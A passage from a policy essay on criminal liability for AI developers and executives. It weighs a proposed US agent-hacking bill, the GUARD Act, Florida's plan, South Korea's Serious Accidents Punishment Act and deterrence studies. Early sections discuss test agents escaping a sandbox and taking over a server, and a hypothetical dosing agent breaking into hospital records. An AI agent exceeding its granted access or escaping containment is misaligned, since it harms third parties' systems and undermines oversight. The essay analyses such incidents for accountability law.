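OpenAI would count as the developer, and also as the operator because it ran the agents itself. A prosecutor would easily prove that it knew its agents could hack, because the test measured hacking ability. The same would be true of any developer that tests for this ability, and a prosecutor would argue that a developer that avoided testing should have known. The bill therefore avoids a problem with rules based on awareness, which can reward a company for staying ignorant.

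Almost the whole trial would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would point to the sandbox, the two days of fixes, and the agents' escape through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It would add that the test exists to make models safer, and that no one can measure a model's capabilities while blocking its attempts.

The prosecutor would reply that OpenAI itself said the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The test ran without those guardrails. Testing may require switching off safeguards that block the model, but a monitor that only alerts a human would not have spoiled the measurement. Together with the decision to resume two days after the agents had taken over a server, this seems enough for a jury to find the safeguards unreasonable, though a jury might not.

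The prosecution could still fail if the bill applies only when someone has committed an existing CFAA offence, because the prosecutor would again have to find a person who intended the access. California's SB 1047 avoided a similar difficulty by covering harm from conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it. The senators could use the same wording.

"Reasonable safeguards" would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Users can remove the safety restrictions, and the developer can't monitor what they do. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that they improve transparency and help defenders. If a jury decided that no removable safeguard was reasonable, the bill would amount to a ban on publishing any open-weight model that is good at hacking.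 If the jury accepted removable safeguards, the developer would not be liable even though an attacker could remove them in an afternoon.

The bill would not apply to the infusion-pump example, because setting a wrong dose is not hacking. Suppose, however, that the dosing agent could not find a patient's weight and broke into another hospital's records to get it, and that the firm had run 10,000 test doses without ever checking whether the agent would do this. The developer offence could apply if the agent ran on a model widely known to be good at hacking, because the firm should then have known the risk and could have restricted which systems the agent could reach.

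### Whether an executive could go to prison

Murphy said that executives responsible for AI agents that hack should be punished and might even face jail. But as 葉 describes the bill, it applies to "operators" and "developers" and does not mention executives. The CFAA defines a "person" to include individuals and firms, so whether executives would be liable depends largely on how the bill defines a developer.

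If the developer is the company, a prosecutor could charge an executive only under the general rules on helping or conspiring to commit a crime. Those rules are hard to apply to a negligence offence. Helping normally requires intending the crime to succeed. Conspiring requires an agreement, and people cannot agree to overlook something by accident. The company could therefore be guilty of failing to install reasonable safeguards even if nobody who ran it had committed an offence.

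A prosecutor might invoke the responsible corporate officer doctrine, but judges have mostly applied it to food, drugs and pollution, and after *Staples* they would probably hesitate to extend it to a crime with a long prison sentence. Congress could make the doctrine apply by naming responsible corporate officers in the statute, as it did in the Clean Water Act.

If the word "developer" can refer to an individual, it describes the engineers who built the agent better than it describes the chief executive. In the OpenAI case, the easiest person to identify would be whoever was on call on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. That employee could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a test that others had designed and approved. The person who decided to resume on 7 July would be a fairer defendant because they had more information and more time.

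Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and the people who approved it. They present this record as a defence against a charge of recklessness. It would be one if the analysis was sound, but prosecutors could also use it to identify who approved a decision based on poor analysis.

### Objections and progress in Congress

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were less enthusiastic about regulation than he was. Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must not fall behind China, which would not pause its development. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. President Trump has favoured voluntary commitments, and on 29 September AI executives signed one at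 the White House that he called "morally binding".

The concern about China is a better argument against pausing AI than against this bill, which would not require anyone to pause. A developer that already monitors its tests properly would have little to change. But the bill could slow cautious companies if they couldn't tell which safeguards a jury would consider reasonable. A list of minimum precautions for hacking tests would reduce that uncertainty.

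Bailey raised a different objection, that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. A break-in should be the same crime whether someone uses an AI agent or types the commands by hand. This principle makes sense for people who intend to break in, and existing law already covers them when they use an agent. It is less helpful when nobody intended the break-in, because few older tools could choose their own targets.

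In early October, Graham wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so. Either way, if both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Murphy had worked together on an earlier bill, the GUARD Act, that would also create crimes for AI companies. Hawley introduced it on 28 October 2025 at a press conference attended by parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using chatbots. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies would also have to verify users' ages (Roll Call, 2025).

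The criminal penalties apply to companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) calls these "new crimes for companies". An executive could therefore be prosecuted only under the general rules on helping or conspiring to commit a crime, as under the hacking bill.

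The GUARD Act is narrower than the AI Agent Accountability Act and would be easier to enforce, because a prosecutor could read the chatbot's conversation with the child instead of reconstructing what 700 agents had done over several days. It is harder to decide how much the company must have known to be guilty. A company that had tested carefully should not be guilty because of one conversation, but one that kept a chatbot running after parents had complained about it would deserve much less sympathy.

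A Senate committee has unanimously approved the GUARD Act, according to a statement from Hawley's office archived by Capitol Releases. The age-verification requirement is likely to be more controversial than the crimes the bill would create, because adults would also have to prove their age before using a chatbot, often by handing over personal documents. The bill faces the same deadline of January 2027.

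### Florida's proposal

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would use state criminal law against AI companies. Liability would depend on who had practical control of the system. According to Forkast, a developer could not shift the blame to a user if the system's design or safety settings had made the crime easier. Forkast also reported that supporters cited the attack on Hugging Face as a main reason for the law.

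Practical control is a useful test for a case like OpenAI's, where the company built the agents, ran them and chose their safeguards. It would work less well for the infusion pumps, because three parties shared control. The firm controlled the agent's design, the hospital decided how many pumps each nurse had to watch, and the nurse could override any dose.

Unusually, a guilty company could be dissolved. A fine of a few million dollars means little to a large developer, but dissolution would destroy it and eliminate the jobs of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the crime. Prosecutors and judges might be so reluctant to dissolve a company that executives would not take the threat seriously. Florida could dissolve only companies incorporated under its laws. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so Florida could at most stop it from doing business in the state.

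## South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act: prison for chief executives

The American bills of 2026 leave it unclear whether an executive could go to prison. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, makes the head of a business personally liable if the business's neglect of safety kills someone. A lawyer quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* said the law was a response to earlier cases in which courts punished plant managers while chief executives at headquarters neglected safety spending.

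### What the Act requires

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), in an English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, gives the person who runs a business four duties. They must set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, take steps to keep accidents from recurring, obey government safety orders, and make sure the business can comply with other safety laws. If a breach of these duties leads to a worker's death, that person faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000). A court can also fine the company up to 5 billion won.

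The one-year minimum is less strict than it sounds, because a judge can impose a fine instead or suspend the prison term.

Korean criminal law generally punishes carelessness only where a statute provides for it, and the Serious Accidents Punishment Act does not. So in principle, the executive must have knowingly failed to meet a duty. That is easier to prove than knowledge of a particular danger, because a chief executive may never have heard of a loose guard rail but would struggle to deny knowing whether the firm has a safety budget.

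The Act first applied to businesses with at least 50 employees. It was due to extend to about 837,000 smaller businesses in January 2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024). Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt from the rules on workers' deaths. One company argued that the delay for small businesses had covered its factory because fewer than 50 people worked there, but South Korea's Supreme Court rejected this argument (대법원, 2026).

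### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024, lithium batteries exploded on the second floor of a factory in Hwaseong, in the province around Seoul. The fire killed 23 people, 18 of them from China or Laos. *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026) reported that rescuers found 21 of the dead in a work area separated from the exit by partitions and a temporary wall.

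Batteries made by Aricell, the factory's owner, had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, and the company carried out no risk assessments from 2023 onward. Another battery exploded two days before the fire. Prosecutors found that Aricell then moved batteries made at the same time as that one into the workshop and piled them up there, according to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*.

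In September 2025 a court sentenced Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son Park Joong-un, a senior executive, to 15 years in prison each. An appeal court reduced the sentences to four years for the father and seven for the son in April 2026. The Supreme Court upheld both reduced sentences on 20 October, along with an 800 million won fine for the company.

The appeal judges gave several reasons. They acquitted the son of failing to provide emergency exits, because the regulations required an exit in each building but not on each floor. They accepted that Park had set no standards for evaluating his safety manager, but found no proof that this contributed to the deaths. They also saw too little evidence that he had meant to evade liability under the Act, according to The Star's *South Korean court cuts jail time for battery CEO* (2026). Finally, they gave the defendants credit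 for settling with the victims' families.

The Act is aimed at chief executives, but the son, who was convicted of causing the deaths through professional negligence, received the longer sentence. The appeal court acquitted a production employee whose job did not include deciding what to do after the explosion two days earlier.

Aricell had a risk assessment plan and written rules, but the Supreme Court held that these were not enough because they did not specifically address the danger of making lithium batteries.

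### Which executive is responsible

A company might try to protect its chief executive by appointing a chief safety officer to take the blame. The Act seems to leave room for this because it also covers someone who takes charge of safety with authority similar to the chief executive's. But *중대재해처벌법상 '경영책임자등'의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a study of 53 lower-court rulings up to July 2025, found none in which the judges had accepted a chief safety officer as the responsible executive.

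In the Aricell case, the Supreme Court set out its first general test for identifying the responsible executive. It is whoever runs the whole business and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, regardless of job title. A safety chief can take on that responsibility only with comparable authority, including the final say over the staff and money allocated to safety. If a decision is too big for the safety chief to make alone, the head of the business remains responsible for it.

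Owners who employ a separate chief executive may be at less risk of conviction. Two days after the Act took effect, a quarry belonging to Sampyo Industries collapsed. Prosecutors charged the chairman, Jeong Dowon, alleging that Jeong had condoned a dangerous digging method to increase output. A judge acquitted Jeong in February 2026. Sampyo's chief executive had a dedicated safety organisation and budget, and there was no evidence that the chairman had made it impossible for the chief executive to carry out the Act's duties. Prosecutors have appealed.

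Junior staff can still be the only ones convicted. After a towing tractor crushed a mechanic at a cargo firm in Incheon, a court acquitted the chief executive but gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and a team leader, as 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) reported.

### Many convictions, few people in prison

By June 2026, courts had reached first verdicts on 228 defendants, including companies. They fined 75 defendants, acquitted 16 and imposed 107 prison terms, suspending all but nine of them, according to 장 (2026), in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*.

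Of the 85 executives whose cases were final by then, three went to prison and 77 received suspended sentences. Company fines averaged 98 million won (about $74,000), or 2 per cent of the maximum. That average was raised by a 2 billion won fine in the Samkang S&C case, in which a man fell to his death while repairing a ship's safety railings. The company's former chief executive was one of the few sent to prison, for two years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samkang S&C CEO Receives Finalized Two-Year Prison Sentence*.

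A bad safety record seems to matter a great deal in whether a chief executive goes to prison. In the first two cases under the Act, both companies had settled with the bereaved families, but only the second chief executive was imprisoned. The Asia Business Daily pointed out that this executive already had three fines for safety offences and was on trial over similar accidents when the worker died.

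Most investigations are slow. The National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, reviewed all 1,252 cases in August 2025 and found that 917 were still unresolved. Of the cases that had reached a verdict, 10.7 per cent ended in acquittal, compared with 3.1 per cent of criminal cases generally (The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*). In 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* had reported convictions in all of the first 22 cases.

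Sentences may become tougher. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered a draft guideline that would set a standard range of 18 months to four years for a death and a maximum of 15 years in the worst cases. It has not said when it will adopt the guideline.

### Whether fewer workers have died

South Korea's workplaces were becoming safer long before the Act. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, shows that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, still about three times the rate in 15 European Union countries. Deaths fell from 969 in 2016 to 828 in 2021, about 3 per cent a year.

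The labour ministry also keeps a narrower count, of deaths in the accidents it investigates. There were 683 in 2021, 644 in 2022 and 598 in 2023, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*. If this count had kept falling by 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 640 in 2023, roughly 40 more than the actual figure. But yearly totals vary by chance, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in five even if the Act had no effect.

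There are other reasons to doubt that the Act reduced deaths. Deaths fell by 46 in 2023, and construction accounted for 38 of that drop, so less building work could explain much of the improvement. Deaths also fell at workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which the Act did not yet cover.

Park, Woo and Lee, in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, used national statistics from 2017 to 2023 to compare changes in injuries and deaths at businesses the Act covered with those at these smaller businesses, which it did not cover. They found no statistically significant reduction in either injuries or deaths, but rates of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction.

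This study is better evidence than the national totals, but it covers only the Act's first two years. Small businesses that knew the Act would soon cover them may also have started preparing early, which would hide part of the effect. A modest reduction in deaths could also be too small for the study to detect.

The Research Service's evaluation found that the number of people hurt or killed in industrial accidents was still rising, and that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. The Act did not apply to most of those workplaces until January 2024, so it is unlikely to explain any earlier fall unless employers prepared for it in advance.

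### Safety spending and "bulletproof documents"

Companies seem to have reacted to the Act. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reported that safety budgets had grown faster than research budgets as the threat of punishment for chief executives increased, but that accidents were still killing more than 800 people a year.

Some of the money may not have made anyone safer. The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes firms producing paperwork to protect their chief executives. Prosecutors have to show that a management failure caused the accident, so defence lawyers concentrate on disputing causation. Proof that the chief executive approved a safety budget is useful in court even if factory workers have noticed no difference.

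Business researchers Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo found that companies in accident-prone industries scored significantly worse on environmental and social measures after the Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*. They attribute this to companies spending money on safety staff, certificates and consultants instead. The scores measure many things besides safety, so they are weak evidence that the Act did harm overall.

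Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, suggest a more basic reason for the disappointing results. In their mathematical model, tougher liability for managers does not guarantee fewer accidents, and the effect also depends on how much control managers have over what workers do.

### Employers, unions and the constitution

The journalist Woo reported that 30 business groups called the Act excessive punishment before parliament passed it. The Korea Economic Research Institute argued that South Korea already punished industrial accidents more severely than five large economies did, and that the benefit of going further was uncertain (Lee, in *South Korea's Punishment of Companies for Industrial Accidents Among the Highest*). The employers were right about the uncertain benefit, but their fear of harsh punishment looks exaggerated because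 courts have suspended more than nine in ten prison terms.

Small firms have also complained to the Constitutional Court that the Act treats them like large firms although they are less able to comply. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions replied that small firms do not need dedicated safety staff and can hire an outside safety manager for about 500,000 won ($375) a month (민주노총, *중대재해처벌법 헌법소원 기각 요구 및 엄정 집행 촉구 기자회견*, 2024). In 2023 it had argued that about 80 per cent of serious accidents happen in businesses with fewer than 50 employees (민주노총, *중대재해처벌법 50인(억) 미만 적용유예 연장의 문제점*, 2023). That is a strong reason to include small businesses, but it does not show that all of them can afford to comply.

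Critics also say that the Act punishes people without enough personal fault and defines their duties too vaguely. *중대재해처벌법의 위헌 여부 검토* (이, 2023) examines both objections and the one about equality. The Constitutional Court appears not to have ruled on any of them. In the Aricell case, the appeal judges refused to convict anyone over "emergency passageways" because no regulation clearly defined the term.

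The two main union federations called the final Aricell judgment a wrong signal from the courts (최, 2026, *양대노총 '아리셀 대표 징역 4년' 확정에 "잘못된 사법적 신호"*).

Parliament has since turned to larger financial penalties. On 1 October 2026 it amended a separate safety law so that a company can be made to pay up to 5 per cent of its operating profit if its safety breaches kill three or more workers within a year. Opponents warned that this could bankrupt companies and cost workers their jobs. A supporter answered that very few companies have that many deaths (김 (2026), in *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*).

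### The infusion pumps and other AI systems

The Act also has a chapter on dangerous products, which would probably cover the infusion pumps. The head of a business must protect users and others from defects in a product's design, and one death is enough for a prosecution. A "product" has to be movable property, which a pump clearly is but a chatbot used over the internet probably is not.

South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, does cover such systems. It requires AI businesses to manage risks, and the science minister can order them to correct violations. But ignoring an order leads only to an administrative fine, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains.

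The pump firm's chief executive would argue that the firm had a safety system because it ran 10,000 test doses and employed a head of safety. The prosecutor would reply that a safety system must correct dangers as well as find them, and that the firm released the agent without fixing the 3 errors. The Aricell test would make it hard to shift responsibility to the head of safety, because the chief executive could overrule the request for a delay. The same test would suit a large AI developer, where the person who can overrule the safety team may not have a safety-related job title.

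Other parts of the Act would suit AI less well. It punishes executives only after someone has died or several people have been hurt, so Aricell's earlier explosions alone would not have made its executives liable. With AI, the first serious accident could be far larger than a factory fire. A legislature that copied the Act should therefore make it an offence to operate without a proper safety system, even if nobody has been hurt. It should also limit how far a settlement can shorten a sentence, because a large AI developer could afford to settle with many more families than a battery maker could.

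It would also be much harder to tell whether a similar law for AI worked. If the Korean Act had halved workplace deaths, the drop would have been obvious within a year. Suppose AI disasters happen once every 20 years on average, and a law halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise only from 61 to 78 per cent, so a quiet decade would be very weak evidence for the law. Regulators could learn faster by counting smaller incidents, such as agents escaping from a test environment, if developers reported them honestly.

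## Whether the threat of prison would make AI developers safer

South Korea's threat of prison for chief executives has not clearly reduced workplace deaths, but very few executives have gone to prison. Economists would expect such a weak threat to have little effect, because in their standard model a person breaks the law when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

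### The case for prison

A convicted executive has to serve a prison sentence personally, but other people often pay the fines and damages. When a court fines a company, the money comes from its shareholders, most of whom had no say in the release. The executive who chose the release date may have left by then and kept the bonus. Claims for damages often cost the executive nothing either, because companies commonly agree to cover their managers' legal bills and buy insurance against claims on them.

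Fines also deter less when the harm exceeds the company's worth. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, a court can collect at most $10 billion, so a larger fine would not give the developer any more reason to prevent the disaster.

Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, made one of the year's fullest arguments for personal liability in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Tsetis calls corporate penalties "just another line item" and objects that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else. Tsetis used to run a company that sold hair-growth supplements, and says that being personally responsible for their safety changed how the business worked. On this account, managers who are personally exposed worry about what is missing from their testing checklist and insist on hearing about problems early. Tsetis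 would punish leaders who knowingly release a seriously risky system, ignore their safety teams or hide problems, but leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

This is one person's experience of one company, and it somewhat understates how much a fine can hurt the people in charge. An executive who owns 2 per cent of a company bears about $20 million of a $1 billion fine, while one who owns 0.1 per cent bears $1 million. The argument is therefore stronger for hired managers, who usually own less, than for founders.

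At the September hearing, Senator Hawley said that AI agents are products, and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible if the agents crash a hospital's emergency room, as Roll Call reported. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 20-year sentences for developers who go ahead with plans for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. One advantage of a ban over a law that punishes harm is that it can be enforced before a disaster. If an AI disaster were bad enough to destroy the courts, nobody could punish the developers afterwards, so the threat of punishment would deter no one.

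### A worked example

Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asked whether AI executives would adopt stronger safety measures if they faced prosecution whenever their systems broke the law. That depends heavily on how likely a conviction is.

Suppose an executive will earn $5 million only if a model is released on time. An on-time release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a fatal failure, and a delay would remove that risk. After a fatal failure, the executive has a 5 per cent chance of being convicted and imprisoned, so the overall chance of prison from an on-time release is 0.5 per cent. An executive who cares only about money and prison would have reason to delay only if avoiding prison were worth at least $1 billion to them ($5 million ÷ 0.005).

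| Chance of conviction after a fatal failure | Overall chance of prison | What avoiding prison must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| 25% | 2.5% | $200 million |
| 50% | 5% | $100 million |
| 100% | 10% | $50 million |

In this model, raising the conviction rate from 5 to 50 per cent deters as much as making prison ten times worse.

A 5 per cent chance of prison after a fatal failure is not obviously too low an estimate. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) examined 60 criminal cases over mortgage securities and the rigging of interest rates and currency markets. He found only 13 prison sentences, a rate of about 22 per cent in cases where prosecutors had already charged someone. If prosecutors charged an executive after one fatal failure in four and won prison sentences at the same rate, the chance of prison after a failure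 would be about 5 per cent. Buell also counts only one prison sentence from more than a dozen prosecutions over BP, Volkswagen, General Motors and Boeing. That count seems too low, since James Liang and Oliver Schmidt both went to prison over the Volkswagen fraud.

The example assumes that a delay removes all the risk. If it only halved the risk, avoiding prison would have to be worth $2 billion. An offence that did not require a death would be much more likely to deter. If prosecutors could charge the executive for skipping a required test, with the same 5 per cent chance of prison whether or not the model later killed anyone, avoiding prison would have to be worth only $100 million, down from $1 billion. In practice the chance of prison might be lower without a death, because a death attracts investigators who would otherwise never look.

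Real executives care about more than money and prison. Most would be horrified to have killed someone, and a trial can cost them their job and reputation even if the jury acquits. These concerns make the threat more effective than the example suggests, but they also mean that many executives would have delayed the release even without the threat.

Executives can also misjudge the risk. An executive who thinks the chance of a fatal failure is 1 per cent, when it is really 10 per cent, will delay only if avoiding prison is worth $10 billion to them. This seriously weakens deterrence for AI, because a confident executive may believe that a dangerous model is safe. Publicity can strengthen deterrence, because an executive who has just read about a rival's arrest may greatly overestimate the chance of conviction.

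### What studies of corporate crime have found

The research on companies gives the theory only weak support. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of studies found in a 2012 search. Studies that took measurements at a single time gave 17 results on whether punishment deters individuals from corporate crime. Eleven of these were correlations, for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They averaged 0.03 in the direction of deterrence (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.14). So the best estimate is close to zero, but a modest effect is possible.

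Combinations of measures, such as punishment with inspections, did slightly better. Their average correlation with less offending was about 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies, both statistically significant. Where the reviewers could compare study designs, experiments found weaker deterrence than other studies did.

Later reviews were not much more encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) used 80 results from 58 studies and found that, among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not consistently. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter with the same title as the 2014 review, describes arrest and imprisonment as "inconsistently effective" and says fines seem to work only when very high, and then only in the short term.

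Prison may still deter executives. The 2014 review grouped different punishments together, so its average is weak evidence about prison in particular. Companies that break the law more often also tend to attract more punishment, which can hide a deterrent effect. Most of the results concerned pollution or financial crime, and only 0.6 per cent, probably a single result, concerned consumer safety.

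In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) gave 161 people, most of them managers, short stories in which a manager ignored an order from the environmental regulator or released toxic waste. The participants rated how likely they were to do the same. In 70 per cent of their 237 responses, they said there was no chance.

The participants also estimated how likely the manager was to face arrest or a personal lawsuit, and how bad that would be. Each one-unit rise on the resulting scale went with 54 per cent lower odds of being willing to offend. Once the researchers adjusted for the company's safeguards and for informal consequences, such as losing a job or colleagues' respect, the reduction was 43 per cent. The equivalent reduction for informal consequences was 51 per cent. Ethics training, hotlines and random audits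 made no significant difference.

These effects look much larger than those in the reviews, but the researchers did not assign the perceived penalties at random. People who would never break the law anyway may also expect harsher punishment for breaking it. The scale combined arrest with lawsuits, and managers may not act at work as they say they would in a survey. The study is better evidence that managers care about what colleagues think of them, which suggests that making test results public might deter them even if nobody went to prison.

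### Incident reports after prosecutions

The threat of prison could make products more dangerous if it discouraged staff from reporting mistakes. The best evidence comes from Dutch air traffic control. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines plane abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility because the pilots saw another aircraft ahead. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and incident reports from controllers halved, according to FlightGlobal. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control agency, writes that reports "tumbled" after a court convicted the three in 2002. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, warned that prosecutions encourage a "don't get caught" culture, as Moxon reported.

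Dutch lawmakers then protected people who report their own honest mistakes. Prosecutors may still bring charges for intent or gross negligence, but they may not use a report as evidence against the person who made it, only against others. LVNL says its staff now report problems readily, and that prosecutors have brought no commercial aviation cases for more than ten years.

Because reporting later recovered, it is more likely that the prosecution caused the fall. But the evidence comes from a single organisation, which had an interest in protecting its staff. LVNL calls it one of the only reported cases of its kind, and Eurocontrol had not seen a similar fall across Europe when FlightGlobal wrote about the case.

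*The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (Dekker, 2011) reviewed the concern that prosecuting people for mistakes makes them less open about them. In Britain, many doctors became wary of writing about their mistakes after a jury convicted the junior doctor Hadiza Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. They believed that prosecutors had used the written reflections from her training against her, although the organisation that had defended her said the jury never saw them. Even a mistaken belief about the law can evidently discourage openness.

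The psychologist Patrick Hudson wrote that there was no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful (Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*). That is plausible for people such as air traffic controllers, who already try hard to avoid accidents and do not profit from mistakes. An executive who releases a product early to make money has more time than a controller to think about prison, and more to gain by ignoring the risk.

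Dutch prosecutors draw a similar distinction under a principle they call "just culture". Nobody should face punishment for behaviour that fits their training and experience, but deliberate violations and gross negligence are not acceptable (Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024)). An AI developer could apply this principle by protecting an engineer who accidentally gives an agent internet access and reports it the same day, but not a manager who reads the report and leaves the access open.

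### The conviction of Joe Sullivan

Security chiefs have already had to consider whether their jobs could send them to prison. In 2016, hackers stole Uber's data on 57 million users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach at the time, but Sullivan did not tell them about this one.

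A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that later defendants should expect to go to prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Many security chiefs were alarmed, and some wrote to the judge in Sullivan's support. Others asked their employers for insurance and a written promise to cover their legal costs. In a 2024 survey by the security company BlackFog, 70 per cent of security leaders said stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job, but the survey does not show how many left their jobs.

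Security chiefs who were alarmed by the verdict partly misread the case. Sullivan was convicted of hiding the breach, not of failing to prevent it, so a security chief who reports a breach promptly has little to fear from the verdict. It also gives security chiefs a good reason to refuse if a superior tells them to keep quiet. Their complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Sullivan's lawyers said that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, had known about the payment, but prosecutors did not charge him.

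### Less testing, scapegoats and resignations

Critics fear that personal liability would lead developers to test less and keep fewer records. English law already gives developers some reason to do this, because after *Rose* a danger that only a test would have revealed may not count against someone who never ran the test. A legislature could counter this by requiring certain tests and logs and punishing people who skip the tests or destroy the logs.

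That would not protect tests that no regulator has thought of yet, which can be the most useful ones for a new technology. Engineers might avoid running them, or send the results through lawyers to keep them confidential. Rules like those in Dutch aviation would help the engineers, but the law would also have to cover wilful blindness by executives.

Buell's research gives some support to the fear that junior staff would take the blame. Prosecutors usually have to start with working-level employees, whose actions are easiest to prove from documents. Jurors often see those employees as scapegoats and acquit them. Limiting the offence to people with the power to stop a release would protect most engineers, but it would also reduce the pressure on them to testify against their superiors.

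The Regulatory Review's *Prosecuting Corporate Criminals* argues that cases against individuals can succeed and are critical for achieving justice. Deterrence is not the only reason to prosecute. A family whose child died because an executive ignored a warning could reasonably want a trial even if it deterred nobody else.

Careful people might also refuse safety jobs, leaving them to people who worry less about prison or about safety. The law could reduce this by giving a defence to anyone who objected in writing and told the regulator if the company went ahead. The defence might even attract careful people by strengthening their position in arguments about release dates. But it would have to be clear enough for them to rely on before a trial.

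### Relocation, China and political prosecutions

A developer could threaten to move to a country with milder laws. Legislators could respond by applying the offence to anyone who supplies the product in their country, wherever the developer is based. Prosecuting an executive who stayed abroad would be harder, as American prosecutors found with Volkswagen's Martin Winterkorn. But a large developer would find it expensive to leave its staff, investors and data centres, so many threats to move are probably bluffs.

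Senator Rick Scott argued at the September hearing that the United States must stay competitive with China in AI. How much a criminal law would slow American developers depends on what it punishes. A law against lying about test results would slow them little, because telling the truth takes almost no time. A law that punished every fatal failure could slow them a great deal, because they could never finish proving that a general-purpose model cannot cause a death.

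China also imprisons executives over dangerous products. In 2009 a court there sentenced the former head of the dairy company Sanlu to life in prison after contaminated milk killed six babies. The case weakens the claim that only Western executives have to worry about prison, though Chinese prosecutors might not charge an AI executive whose work their government wanted.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. A president's attorney general could investigate the head of a company that had criticised the president while ignoring a worse offence by an ally. An elected state or local prosecutor could do the same. Even an investigation that led to no charges could scare off a company's investors.

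A precise offence, such as releasing a model without a required test, would be harder to abuse than a general charge of recklessness. Congress could also require an independent regulator to refer a case before prosecutors could bring it. Neither rule would force prosecutors to charge the president's allies. American judges have little power to stop prosecutors from dropping a charge, as the families in the Boeing case discovered.

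Unfair enforcement could also make other companies less willing to obey the law. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues surveyed professionals and found that their views of the law's fairness and legitimacy were related to how they said they would behave.

### Bans, clawbacks and protection for staff who report problems

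Buell supports prosecuting individuals but expects more from better regulation, civil enforcement and systems for reporting wrongdoing. In September 2026, US senators were considering a rule that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The secretary could demand this proof before anyone was hurt, without having to show what an executive was thinking.

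Disqualification would ban an executive from running an AI developer. British courts can already ban people from being company directors for up to 15 years. Disqualification is normally a civil penalty, so it is easier to impose than prison. If a regulator banned the executive after half of all fatal failures, the ban would have to cost them $100 million to outweigh the $5 million in the worked example. A loss that large is plausible for a young founder but not for someone about to retire. A ban would also stop someone who has shown poor judgement from making the next decision.

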